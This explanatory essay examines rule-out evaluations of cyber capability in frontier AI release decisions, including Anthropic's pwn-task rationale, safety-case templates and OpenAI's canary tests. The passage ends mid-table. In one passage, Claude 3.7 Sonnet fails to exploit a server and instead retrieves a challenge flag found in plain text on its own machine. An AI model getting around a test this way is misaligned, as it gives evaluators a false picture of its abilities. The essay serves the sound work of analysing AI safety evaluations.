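# Rule-out tests for cyber capability in frontier AI release decisions

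## What a rule-out test is and what failing it shows

Before a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, it usually tests whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Some of these tests are deliberately simple. Testers give the model a small program with a flaw and see whether the model can break in. If it cannot, the developer concludes that the model could not carry out a real attack, which is harder, and that conclusion can settle the cyber part of the release decision. This kind of test is called a rule-out evaluation. Failing it is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing it does not show that the model has that capability.

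A rule-out test for cyber capability checks whether a model lacks a skill that a real attack is thought to need, just as an examiner can rule out a person who hopes to swim the English Channel if they cannot swim one length of a pool. Passing is only weak evidence of ability, since many people who can swim a length could not swim the Channel either. Failing a cyber test is less conclusive than failing the swim, because developers have to argue that a real attack needs the tested skill, and a model that fails may be capable of more than it showed in the test.

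### Terms

An attack on a computer system often relies on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the makers did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of the flaw. Testers often measure skill at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that these challenges are easy to grade because the solver either has the flag or does not. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated network, in which the model must carry out an attack of several steps. Anthropic used three ranges of 25 to 50 machines each when it tested its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

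Uplift is the improvement a model gives an attacker over what that attacker could do without it. The direct way to measure it is to compare a group given the model with a group given only the internet. Anthropic ran a trial like this to measure uplift in planning biological weapons. Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, and Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times. These trials are slow and expensive, which is a large part of why a simple test that makes them unnecessary is appealing.

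Developers connect test results to decisions through a safety framework, a company's standing plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or limits on release apply. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed two for cyber: the ability to dramatically strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme, and the ability to dramatically speed up finding or exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities. The developer reports its tests and its reasons for release in a system card published with the model.

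Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, repeated attempts, computing budget or extra training. They also depend on how testers count success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a challenge on 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

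### The inference

The strict form of the argument is that every model that could give attackers dangerous help passes the test, this model fails it, and therefore this model could not give attackers dangerous help. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise, usually the first. That premise treats the tested skill as necessary for giving such help. Anthropic reasoned this way in 2025 about pwn tasks, which are CTF challenges that require exploiting a flawed program on a remote server. OpenAI has reasoned similarly about a set of three tests.

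Passing a rule-out test does not show that a model is dangerous. Dangerous models pass, but harmless models that have only the basic skill may pass too.

Showing that a model has a capability takes a different kind of test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which made up most of its tests, from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to identify a model that has crossed a threshold. Rule-in evaluations set a higher bar because they require consistent and reliable success, and they typically involve human uplift trials. For one group of long virology tasks, Anthropic used a single scale for both purposes. A score under 50% was below the rule-out line, a score over 80% was above the rule-in line for the stricter safety level, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed.

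Claude Opus 4 as a whole fell into that middle ground. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model needed the company's AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, mainly because of biological risks, but had not established that it did need them. It released the model with those safeguards as a precaution. A developer can treat even a score below its risk threshold as inconclusive, as Anthropic did with the uplift trial. Anthropic had concluded that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, but it judged the measured uplift of 2.53 times too close to that threshold to rule out the higher level.

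### Putting numbers on a failed test

Few premises about every dangerous model are true without exception, so the version of the argument worth having is probabilistic. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is dangerous once it has failed:

P(dangerous | fail) = P(fail | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(fail | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(fail | harmless) × P(harmless)]

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Suppose also that 95% of dangerous models would pass the test and 80% of harmless ones would fail it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 190 of those pass while 10 fail. Of the 800 harmless models, 160 pass and 640 fail. In total, 650 models fail and 10 of them are dangerous, so a failure lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 1.5%. The other 350 models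 pass and 190 of them are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability to about 54%.

The table varies the test and keeps the 20% starting probability.

| Illustrative test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that fail | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95% | 80% | 1.5% | 54% |
| Test that misses many dangerous models | 70% | 80% | 8.6% | 47% |
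| Easy test, same miss rate as the starting case | 95% | 20% | 5.9% | 23% |
| Easy test that hardly any dangerous model fails | 99.5% | 20% | 0.6% | 24% |

If only 70% of dangerous models pass, a failure still more than halves the probability of danger. But a developer who then announced that it had ruled the capability out would be wrong about one time in twelve, which is a poor rate for a decision about catastrophic harm. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 50% instead of 20%, failing the original test leaves about a 6% probability of danger. As models in general get better, developers have reason to start from a higher figure, which makes the same failing score less reassuring than it was a year before.

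The share of dangerous models that would pass is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. To measure it directly, testers would need to run the test on a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous. No such collection exists for a level of danger that no model has yet reached, so the estimate has to rest on an argument about what attacks require and how well the testers did their work. The share can fall below 100% because some dangerous models help attackers in ways that don't require the tested skill, or because weak elicitation fails to bring out a skill that a model has. If 97% of dangerous models have the skill and testers succeed in bringing it out in 98% of those, about 95% of dangerous models pass.

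### Easy tests and hard tests

Failure on an easier test is stronger evidence that a model lacks dangerous cyber capability. A model that cannot solve a beginner's exercise is unlikely to be able to run an intrusion into a defended network. The developer learns much less from a failure on an expert's exercise, because real attackers often get by with ordinary skills.

The third row of the table shows, though, that making a test easier does not by itself make failing it stronger evidence that a model is harmless. The strength of that evidence depends on how much less often dangerous models fail than harmless ones. In the starting case, 5% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless models fail, a ratio of 1 to 16. If only 20% of harmless models fail an easier test, the ratio is 1 to 4 unless dangerous models also fail less often, and the easier test beats the original only if their failure rate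 drops below 1.25%. Such a drop seems plausible for exercises far easier than a real attack, but it is an assumption that a developer ought to defend.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For exercises far beneath the level of a real attack this seems plausible, but it is an assumption that a developer ought to defend."*

An easy test also rules out danger in fewer models. In the starting case, 650 of the 1,000 imagined models fail and are cleared, but the easy test in the last row clears only 161. As models improve, fewer fail, until nearly all pass, whether harmless or not. A pass then leaves the probability of danger where it started, and the test can no longer rule anything out. This is called saturation. Easy tests saturate first, and hard ones may soon follow. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from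 Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last years now saturate in months.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a model that makes the trade-off precise, although their own interest is in early warning. They place danger on a single scale and write y_t for a model's true level. The outcome of testing, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that a model always fails tests for levels above its own, so ŷ never exceeds the truth, and testing yields a lower bound on danger. How far it falls short depends on r(u), the sensitivity of the tests at each level u:

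P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to y_t

A rule-out needs an upper bound on capability, and Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *Safety by Measurement* that benchmarks often fail to supply one. A developer can compensate by clearing only models whose detected level stays below a line set beneath the threshold. The formula then gives the chance of wrongly clearing a model that has just reached the threshold as the exponential of minus the total sensitivity between the line and the threshold. With a constant sensitivity of 3 per unit, a line half a unit below the threshold lets through about 22% of such models, and a line one full unit below lets through about 5%. However, harmless models in the gap no longer get clearance.

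Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests of more severe dangers and tests close to the current estimated frontier. Karnofsky proposes that developers start by describing a "limit eval" for each threshold, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. They would then design tests that are easier to run and that they can argue are prerequisites for it. A model that does badly on such a test would presumably do badly on the limit eval, and so presumably lacks the dangerous capability. A model that does well even on the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this, and Karnofsky thinks developers should then treat danger as a strong possibility.

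### The argument written out in full

Whether an attack requires the skill that a rule-out test measures depends on the attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers work this out through threat modelling. They map how particular attackers might use a model to cause harm, then build evaluations from the map. Goemans and colleagues set out the full reasoning from such a map to a test score in their template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given context. They use an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

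The safety case's top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this claim into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before. Tests address only the conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot effectively take the system offline, because others will have copies.

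The developer then specifies risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert seeking to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, and the worry is that the AI system would let this person perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. Developers should examine at least the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the system cannot enable even these, Goemans and colleagues argue, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. The choice of risk models therefore relies on a rule-out inference before any test is run. The developer must support the claim that this selection is adequate, which could be wrong, for example, because governments do not always disclose methods of attack.

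The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on which performance tracks the ability in the risk model. Goemans and colleagues choose one suite of CTF challenges for discovering vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The developer has to show that a score below the threshold in either suite means that the risk model is of no concern. This is the earlier premise about every dangerous model, applied to a particular attacker and target, which makes it much easier to argue about.

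The choice of threshold needs its own justification. Unless testers know how a non-expert and an apprentice score using only internet search, the model's score has no practical meaning. Experiments can provide those baselines, but volunteers may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also note that commercial pressure could undermine the argument, since evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks on which the system does badly.

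A developer can run the model automatically, run it with a human overseer, or give it to people and measure uplift. The developer needs to support the claim that the chosen settings cover the ways an attacker would use the system. Automated runs matter even when the risk model assumes a human attacker, because someone with technical skill could build an agent around the model that might achieve more than they would by typing questions.

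A test result can directly support only the lowest-level claim in the argument, for instance that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery suite. The developer must also claim that the run contained no material errors and that elicitation was adequate for the attacker in question. Limited elicitation may be enough for a risk model about unsophisticated attackers, but a risk model about states calls for the best elicitation available.

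A failed CTF thus supports a release decision only if every connecting claim holds. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried assigning probabilities to a seven-component fragment of that template. To reach 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, the product would be only about 70%.

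This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Barrett and colleagues note that several diverse arguments for the same claim might ease the burden, but they still expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach where a component depends on judgements about uncertain outcomes. Much of the case for a proxy task rests on such judgements. By this calculation, Anthropic needs strong evidence to support its statement that failure on a rule-out evaluation lets it "confidently determine" that a model lacks the capability.

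### Bottlenecks and the limited life of inability arguments

Developers do not usually write out a full safety case, but their practice has a similar structure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common types of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough, either without safeguards or with safeguards the new model will share. A bottleneck assessment tests for specific abilities that, according to domain experts, attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. A threat simulation assessment simulates substantial parts of an attack from end to end and estimates how much the model contributes.

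Bottleneck assessments are rule-out evaluations. If experts are right that an attack requires a certain skill and that the attackers in question lack it, a model that cannot supply the skill does not remove that barrier. Showing that the model lacks one such skill can therefore be enough for a rule-out. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the Forum reports that developers may use human expert performance as the threshold. If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert, the novice has not overcome the bottleneck. This assumes, as the Forum states, that help below expert level is harmless.

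The Forum also lists ways this inference can be wrong. Experts may identify the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the assessment may still contribute to harm in a way nobody evaluated. A model may fail with today's tools but pass with tools that appear after its release, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin or giving results an expiry date. Attackers can also combine models, using one for steps where another is weak, while assessments typically examine each model alone. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* asks evaluators to state which bottleneck a model removes or weakens and which human interventions and physical constraints remain. This is useful for rule-outs too, because the developer has to say which barrier it is relying on.

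Threat simulations do not depend on the assumption that any one skill is a bottleneck, but they require far more resources. The Forum therefore sketches a sequence in which a developer starts with relative comparison, then tests bottlenecks, then runs simulations, moving on when the less demanding method becomes inconclusive. It notes that real assessments often run in parallel. If a model surpasses every bottleneck the developer can identify, the developer may apply precautionary safeguards, assess the model further, or do both.

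Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected early safety cases to rest on inability arguments, which system cards arguably made already. They thought developers could make reasonable inability arguments with existing methods, but that models would eventually cross the thresholds if capabilities kept advancing. Developers would then have to argue that the models would not cause unacceptable harm despite being able to. For expert-level CTFs, the change came quickly. No model could finish them before April 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded on 73%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's findings in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

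The replacements that Buhl and colleagues considered include control arguments, which are based on safeguards that prevent harm, and trustworthiness arguments, which are based on the system reliably refraining from causing it. In 2024 neither had well-established methods of support. A safety case treats a system as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so a developer whose model succeeds at the tasks in a rule-out test needs another argument for safety. Buhl and colleagues noted that mistakes would matter more by then, because the models that require these untried arguments are more dangerous.

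## Binary exploitation tasks as a minimum requirement

The clearest published case for a minimum requirement in cyber testing is Anthropic's argument about its pwn tasks. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 makes the argument in three sentences, then gives the two models' scores. The argument is short enough to check claim by claim, and several other results in the card bear on whether the claims hold.

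### What a pwn task asks

Security contests use "pwn", which began as computer gamers' misspelling of "own" and meant thoroughly beating an opponent, as the name for binary exploitation challenges. A binary is a program in the compiled form that a computer executes, as opposed to the source code that a programmer writes. The solver typically receives a copy of a small program with a planted flaw, while the same program runs on a server reachable only over a network. The solver has to find the flaw and then send the server input that exploits it. Crashing the program is usually not enough, because to read the flag the solver must make the server run code of their choosing or grant them privileges that an outsider should not have.

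Much of the work is debugging. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Anthropic describes a related exercise in which the model had to find an input that would crash a program. After several failures, the model rewrote the program with extra statements that showed how the input changed as the program ran. It then found its mistake and produced two inputs that worked.

A solver can sometimes get the flag without the exploit. In another challenge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get its exploit to work against the server, so it searched the files on its own machine and found the flag in plain text. A grader that checks only the flag would count this as a success. In a rule-out test, an undeserved pass only keeps the developer from clearing a model. This is less dangerous than an undeserved failure, which could lead the developer to clear a model that has the skill. Anthropic reviewed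 some of the transcripts for both kinds of error.

### What Anthropic argues and what it asserts

Anthropic argues that cyber operations require the fundamental ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain deeper access to a system. It infers that a model without this skill is unlikely to conduct operations on its own or give experts meaningful help, and that the pwn tasks are therefore effective rule-out evaluations. It calls consistent success on these tasks "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations, because real systems typically run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in.

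The rest of the argument depends on the opening claim, which Anthropic asserts without evidence. The claim is plausible for attacks that begin with an unpatched flaw, but less obvious for those that begin with a stolen password. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many operations need exploitation.

One result from the same round of testing counts a little against it. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, a report by the security firm that tested both models with Anthropic, describes a challenge in which Claude Opus 4 had to reach the server that controls a Windows network. The model did so by taking over the access rights of an administrator who had connected to a machine the model already controlled, without exploiting a flawed program in the way a pwn task demands. This shows that attackers don't need that skill every time they gain privileges, but one simulated exercise does not show that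 a whole operation can do without it.

If the opening claim is true, the conclusion about autonomous operations follows, because a model acting alone must carry out every necessary step itself, and one step it cannot do stops the operation. Anthropic took a similar view in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), saying that a rise in high-consequence attacks by less sophisticated groups would generally require substantial automation of most parts of an attack.

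The conclusion about experts is harder to reach. An expert can already write exploits and could give the model other work, such as sorting through the results of a network scan. In the September card, Anthropic acknowledged that a model might need to generate only a smaller proportion of an attack to give uplift to the most sophisticated attackers. To rule out uplift to experts, Anthropic would have to argue that a model too weak for pwn tasks is also too weak for any other work an expert might give it. That may well be true of most models, since Anthropic attributes its models' gains in cyber to general improvements in coding and long-horizon reasoning, which would tend to raise all these skills together. But the pwn tasks would then be a proxy for general ability rather than a necessary condition, and a proxy can mislead when a model's skills are uneven.

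Anthropic's inference also leaves out novices, although its lower-level threat models are largely about unsophisticated attackers. This omission is strange because the argument works best for novices. They cannot write exploits themselves, and a model that also cannot write them does not remove that obstacle. The inference covers novices only in its closing sentence, which refers to meaningful help with cyber operations in general.

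Anthropic gives sensible reasons for demanding consistency. A contest program is small and contains a flaw on purpose, while real software is larger and may contain no flaw that the attacker can find. An update can remove the flaw before the exploit is ready. Failed attempts can alert defenders, so an attacker may not get many tries. These reasons support the view that real operations are harder than the tasks, and that a model which struggles with the tasks would do worse outside the test. Anthropic also asserts that a real attack needs exploitation, but it gives no argument for this, and the reasons above do not address it.

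### The nine tasks

The pwn set for Claude Opus 4 had nine challenges: five easy, two medium and two hard. Anthropic developed its own cyber challenges with expert partners. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says it was the partner in the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic grades the challenges with SOLVE, which scores difficulty from 0 to 10 based on how complex the code is to analyse, how hard the vulnerability is to find and the exploit to develop, and how much expertise the work requires. Anthropic groups the scores into four bands with rough human working times.

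| Band | SOLVE score | Human time in the February 2025 card | Human time in the May 2025 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0–3.9 | Under 3 hours | Under 1.5 hours |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | 3 to 5 hours | 1.5 to 4 hours |
| Hard | 7.0–8.9 | Far more than 5 hours | Far more than 4 hours |
| Expert | 9.0–10.0 | None given | None given |

The times come from expert consultation and data on human solvers. In May, Anthropic called them very rough and said they were estimates of one person's working time, not of how fast the first team in a competition would finish. The score ranges are the same in both cards, but the limit for an easy challenge fell by half in three months, so the label "easy" is only a loose guide to human effort.

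Anthropic wanted the challenges it developed with partners to be more representative of real attacks than public challenges, and substantially harder. Being more representative helps a rule-out test because the skills tested are closer to those an attacker would use. But failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous skills.

Anthropic gave the models a code editor and a tool for managing several terminal sessions at once. The models worked on a system based on Kali Linux, which is designed for security testing, with standard programs for writing exploits (pwntools), running known exploits (Metasploit), reverse engineering compiled programs (Ghidra) and inspecting network traffic (TShark). Anthropic also watched for refusals, because a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it, and found no sign that refusals lowered performance.

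The scores are pass@30, so a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic later wrote that running evaluations many times better captures the behaviour of a motivated attacker. However, a single success in 30 attempts doesn't show the consistency that the rationale requires.

Claude Opus 4 solved five of the nine tasks, four easy and one medium. Claude Sonnet 4 solved three, all easy. The evidence that Opus 4 lacked the skill is therefore its failure to solve the other four tasks (one easy, one medium and two hard) in 30 attempts each. With only nine tasks, one more solve would have raised its score by 11 percentage points.

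### What Anthropic's other challenges are for

In May 2025, Anthropic reported scores for five categories of CTF challenge, including pwn. The table gives the number of challenges in each category and the number each model solved, with the easy, medium and hard counts in brackets.

| Category | Challenges | Solved by Claude Opus 4 | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 15 (11, 2, 2) | 12 (11, 1, 0) | 11 (10, 1, 0) |
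| Cryptography | 22 (7, 6, 9) | 8 (4, 2, 2) | 7 (4, 1, 2) |
| Pwn | 9 (5, 2, 2) | 5 (4, 1, 0) | 3 (3, 0, 0) |
| Reverse engineering | 8 (5, 2, 1) | 4 (3, 0, 1) | 3 (3, 0, 0) |
| Network | 4 (1, 3, 0) | 2 (1, 1, 0) | 1 (1, 0, 0) |

In web challenges, the model must find and exploit vulnerabilities in web applications, which Anthropic describes as the largest attack surface for cybercrime at scale. Anthropic calls web exploitation more forgiving than other kinds because attackers can test locally and failure has milder consequences. A model with only moderate success rates could therefore provide meaningful uplift, both to novices who struggle to interpret vulnerability scanner output and to experts working on complex attack chains.

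Anthropic's reasoning about web exploitation is in tension with its rationale for pwn tasks. Together they imply that a model that solves web challenges fairly often but pwn tasks only occasionally could give attackers meaningful uplift, yet probably could not meaningfully assist in cyber operations. Claude Opus 4 came close to this profile, solving all 11 easy web challenges but not all of the easy pwn tasks. The two positions are compatible if "cyber operations" means something narrower than attacks on websites, such as intrusions into well-defended networks, but Anthropic does not define the phrase that way.

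Anthropic includes cryptography because breaking an implementation can give immediate access to sensitive information, including encrypted data stored years ago. A flaw in a widely shared library can also affect many systems at once. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, and Anthropic considers it essential for finding new vulnerabilities in existing software. In February 2025, Anthropic thought reverse engineering alone was unlikely to give novices significant uplift. Its view, or at least its wording, had changed by May, when it wrote that a model with advanced skill might do the entire process for them.

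Inferring that a model will fail complex exploits because it failed a simple one assumes that harder tasks are also harder for the model. Claude Opus 4's results in cryptography and reverse engineering don't fit that assumption. It failed three of the seven easy cryptography challenges but solved two of the nine hard ones, and in reverse engineering it solved the only hard challenge but neither of the medium ones. SOLVE estimates difficulty for people, and a model may find some "hard" challenges easier than some "easy" ones. The pwn results do follow the order of difficulty, but nine tasks are too few to show that they always would.

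Network challenges require the model to explore a network and exploit vulnerabilities on several machines. Anthropic treats these challenges, together with larger simulated networks, as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. Web, cryptography and pwn challenges help it assess lesser risks such as ransomware, and may also reveal elite skill in a narrow area that is a bottleneck for attackers. Unlike with the pwn tasks, Anthropic pays attention mainly to success on the network challenges. It describes any success as significant because the challenges mirror real network environments. It says a model that succeeds only after many attempts may not help novices, who need full autonomy, but could still help experts.

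Claude Opus 4 solved two of the four network challenges, and Anthropic reported the first unassisted network solve by any Claude model. The pwn results were partly reassuring, but Anthropic described the network results as significant. It concluded that neither model showed catastrophically risky cyber capabilities, without explaining how it had weighed the two sets of results against each other.

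Irregular's finding that both models struggled to keep to a plan when they met unexpected obstacles also supported that conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4 once tried to save a script in a folder that did not exist, created the folder, and then abandoned the script. In another run it scanned a network for a server but skipped about 150 of the addresses. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) likewise lists difficulty keeping long plans coherent as an important remaining limitation. These weaknesses would hinder an autonomous attack even if the model could exploit every program it met, but they matter less when an expert directs the work.

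The scores also warrant some caution because Irregular's total number of challenges differs from Anthropic's. Irregular reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25 of 48. Anthropic's categories add up to the same numbers solved, but out of 58 challenges, which would lower Opus 4's success rate from 65% to 53%. Irregular's figure of 80% for web challenges matches Anthropic's 12 out of 15, so the discrepancy is probably in one or more of the other categories.

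### A requirement with no pass mark

A developer that uses a minimum requirement has to decide what counts as meeting it. Anthropic came close to doing so in February 2025, when it wrote in the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that consistent success on the pwn tasks, "particularly near 100% solve rate on Easy and Medium difficulties", was a minimum requirement for meaningful assistance. By May it had dropped the figure and added the word "likely".

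Neither Claude 4 model would have met the earlier standard. Claude Opus 4 solved five of its seven easy and medium pwn tasks (71%), and Claude Sonnet 4 solved three (43%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved five of 13 (38%), from a set that Anthropic said was entirely custom-made and could not have appeared in training data. Dropping the figure therefore did not change the result in May, but it left Anthropic with no stated score at which the pwn results would stop being reassuring.

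Anthropic had also used the February tasks to help decide which further tests to run. It would run its hardest challenges if a model solved medium ones in the network category, the pwn category and at least one other, or if experts judged that the model significantly enhanced the abilities of unsophisticated attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved no medium pwn or network challenges, and Anthropic did not run the hardest ones. In May, Claude Opus 4 solved at least one medium challenge in each of four categories, including network and pwn. Anthropic included hard challenges in every category except network, but no longer stated the rule in its cyber section.

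Anthropic treated another danger, automated AI research, more strictly in the same card. One suite tests models on tasks that resemble the work of Anthropic's own researchers. The relevant capability threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic committed in advance to a rule-out score of 0.6. It was confident that a lower score ruled the capability out, while a higher one would call for closer scrutiny. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.440.

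Anthropic acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance on the suite was subjective, and suspected that the newer models scored below the older one partly because it had optimised the prompts for the older one. But because the line was a number, anyone could see how far each model was from it and when a model had crossed it. Claude Opus 4.5 crossed it in November 2025 with a score of 0.604. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model therefore relies on more than the benchmarks, including a survey of 18 staff members, none of whom thought the model had reached the threshold. No score on the pwn tasks could have prompted a similar step, because Anthropic had not said which score would matter.

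The pwn tasks also weren't tied to a formal capability threshold, because Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set none for cyber at any safety level. For convenience, the May card borrows the labels of two of those levels. "ASL-3" stands for capabilities that could substantially uplift unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones work on a larger scale, and "ASL-4" for capabilities that could do the same for sophisticated state-level attackers. Anthropic does not say which of these a failure on the pwn tasks would rule out. The distinction matters because a model far too weak to help an intelligence service could still be useful to a small criminal group.

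Anthropic explained in the Claude Opus 4.5 card why its policy has no cyber threshold. The policy covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill thousands of people. No past cyber incident has reached that scale, and Anthropic was highly uncertain whether one was likely to. It therefore made no cyber commitment in the policy, but promised to keep testing models and match its safeguards to what it found.

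This reasonably explains why a policy about catastrophes leaves out cyber, but not why the pwn tasks have no pass mark. A pass mark concerns what a model can do, so Anthropic could have set one without knowing how much damage a cyberattack might cause. The focus on single incidents also fits poorly with one of Anthropic's own threat models, a large increase in small attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic put the total direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If models doubled the number of attacks, the added damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars without any single attack coming near the policy's definition of a catastrophe.

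### The rationale in later cards

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published in August, does not repeat the pwn rationale or include a pwn score. Anthropic had judged the model not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so its policy required no new evaluations, but it voluntarily ran some of the cyber tests. The only cyber results it reported were on 35 tasks from Cybench, a public collection of CTF challenges. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of them and Claude Opus 4 solved 16.

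For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, Anthropic used 23 private challenges developed with Irregular and reported average pass@1, which comes closer to measuring consistency than pass@30 does. Pwn was still a category, but Anthropic does not call it a minimum requirement in its account of these tests. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* groups exploitation with reverse engineering, code analysis and cryptography.

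Anthropic based its conclusion that the model was not catastrophically dangerous on other failures. The model scored near zero on expert-level challenges and failed on several simulated networks, and testers reported that it could not run advanced or mostly autonomous operations. The expert-level scores support a rule-out less strongly than failures on simple pwn tasks would have.

Anthropic repeated the rationale word for word in the Claude Opus 4.5 card in November. It again described nine pwn tasks, five easy, two medium and two hard, but charted the results out of seven without explaining the difference. Seven is the number of easy and medium pwn tasks, and the web results are likewise charted out of 13, the number of easy and medium web challenges. The other categories do not fit this pattern. For example, Anthropic described four network challenges but charted results out of six. It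 also reported the first unassisted network solve by a Claude model, in the same words it had used six months earlier for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic seems to have carried over parts of the cyber section from the earlier card without updating them. It may have copied the pwn rationale in the same way, so the repetition is not much evidence that Anthropic had rechecked the argument for a stronger model. Anthropic repeated the rationale again in February 2026, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of seven pwn tasks, but still gave no pass mark.

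## Requiring several tests to be passed at once

Anthropic named one minimum requirement and set no pass mark for it. OpenAI runs three cyber tests, each with a pass mark that it calls a canary threshold. If a model misses any of the three marks, OpenAI rules out a dangerous level of cyber capability. It can no longer rule that level out once a model reaches all three, and it then treats the model as dangerous without proof that it is.

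### What High means

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds for cyber, High and the more severe Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that removes obstacles which now keep attackers from working on a larger scale. A model can do this in either of two ways. It can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or it can automatically find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that would be useful to a real attacker. A model that found and exploited such flaws by itself would therefore be High even if it could not complete a whole operation.

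OpenAI has also described High in looser terms. Its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* applies the label to models that can develop working remote exploits for previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Assisting with an intrusion requires less capability than automating one, so a model that gave skilled attackers good advice at every stage but could not act alone might be High under the post's definition and below High under the system cards'. OpenAI uses the system cards' wording when it makes the case for its three tests.

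### From past attacks to three tests

In its November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI says it analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm by either of the two routes. It found that the attackers in each one had to be proficient at discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end in pursuit of a goal, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI argues that if every severe attack needs all three skills, a model that lacks any one of them cannot supply everything an attack needs. It paired each skill with a test.

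| Skill | Test | How OpenAI scores it | Limits OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional-level CTF challenges | pass@12, from 16 runs | Attack paths are scripted in advance and skills are isolated, with no campaign to plan and no opponent who adapts |
| End-to-end automation | Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks | A scenario counts as passed if one of 16 trials succeeds | No defenders or monitoring that could disrupt the attack, and less clutter than a real network has |
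| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a public set of flawed web applications | pass@1 | Web applications only, which matter less to real operations than flaws in systems or kernels |

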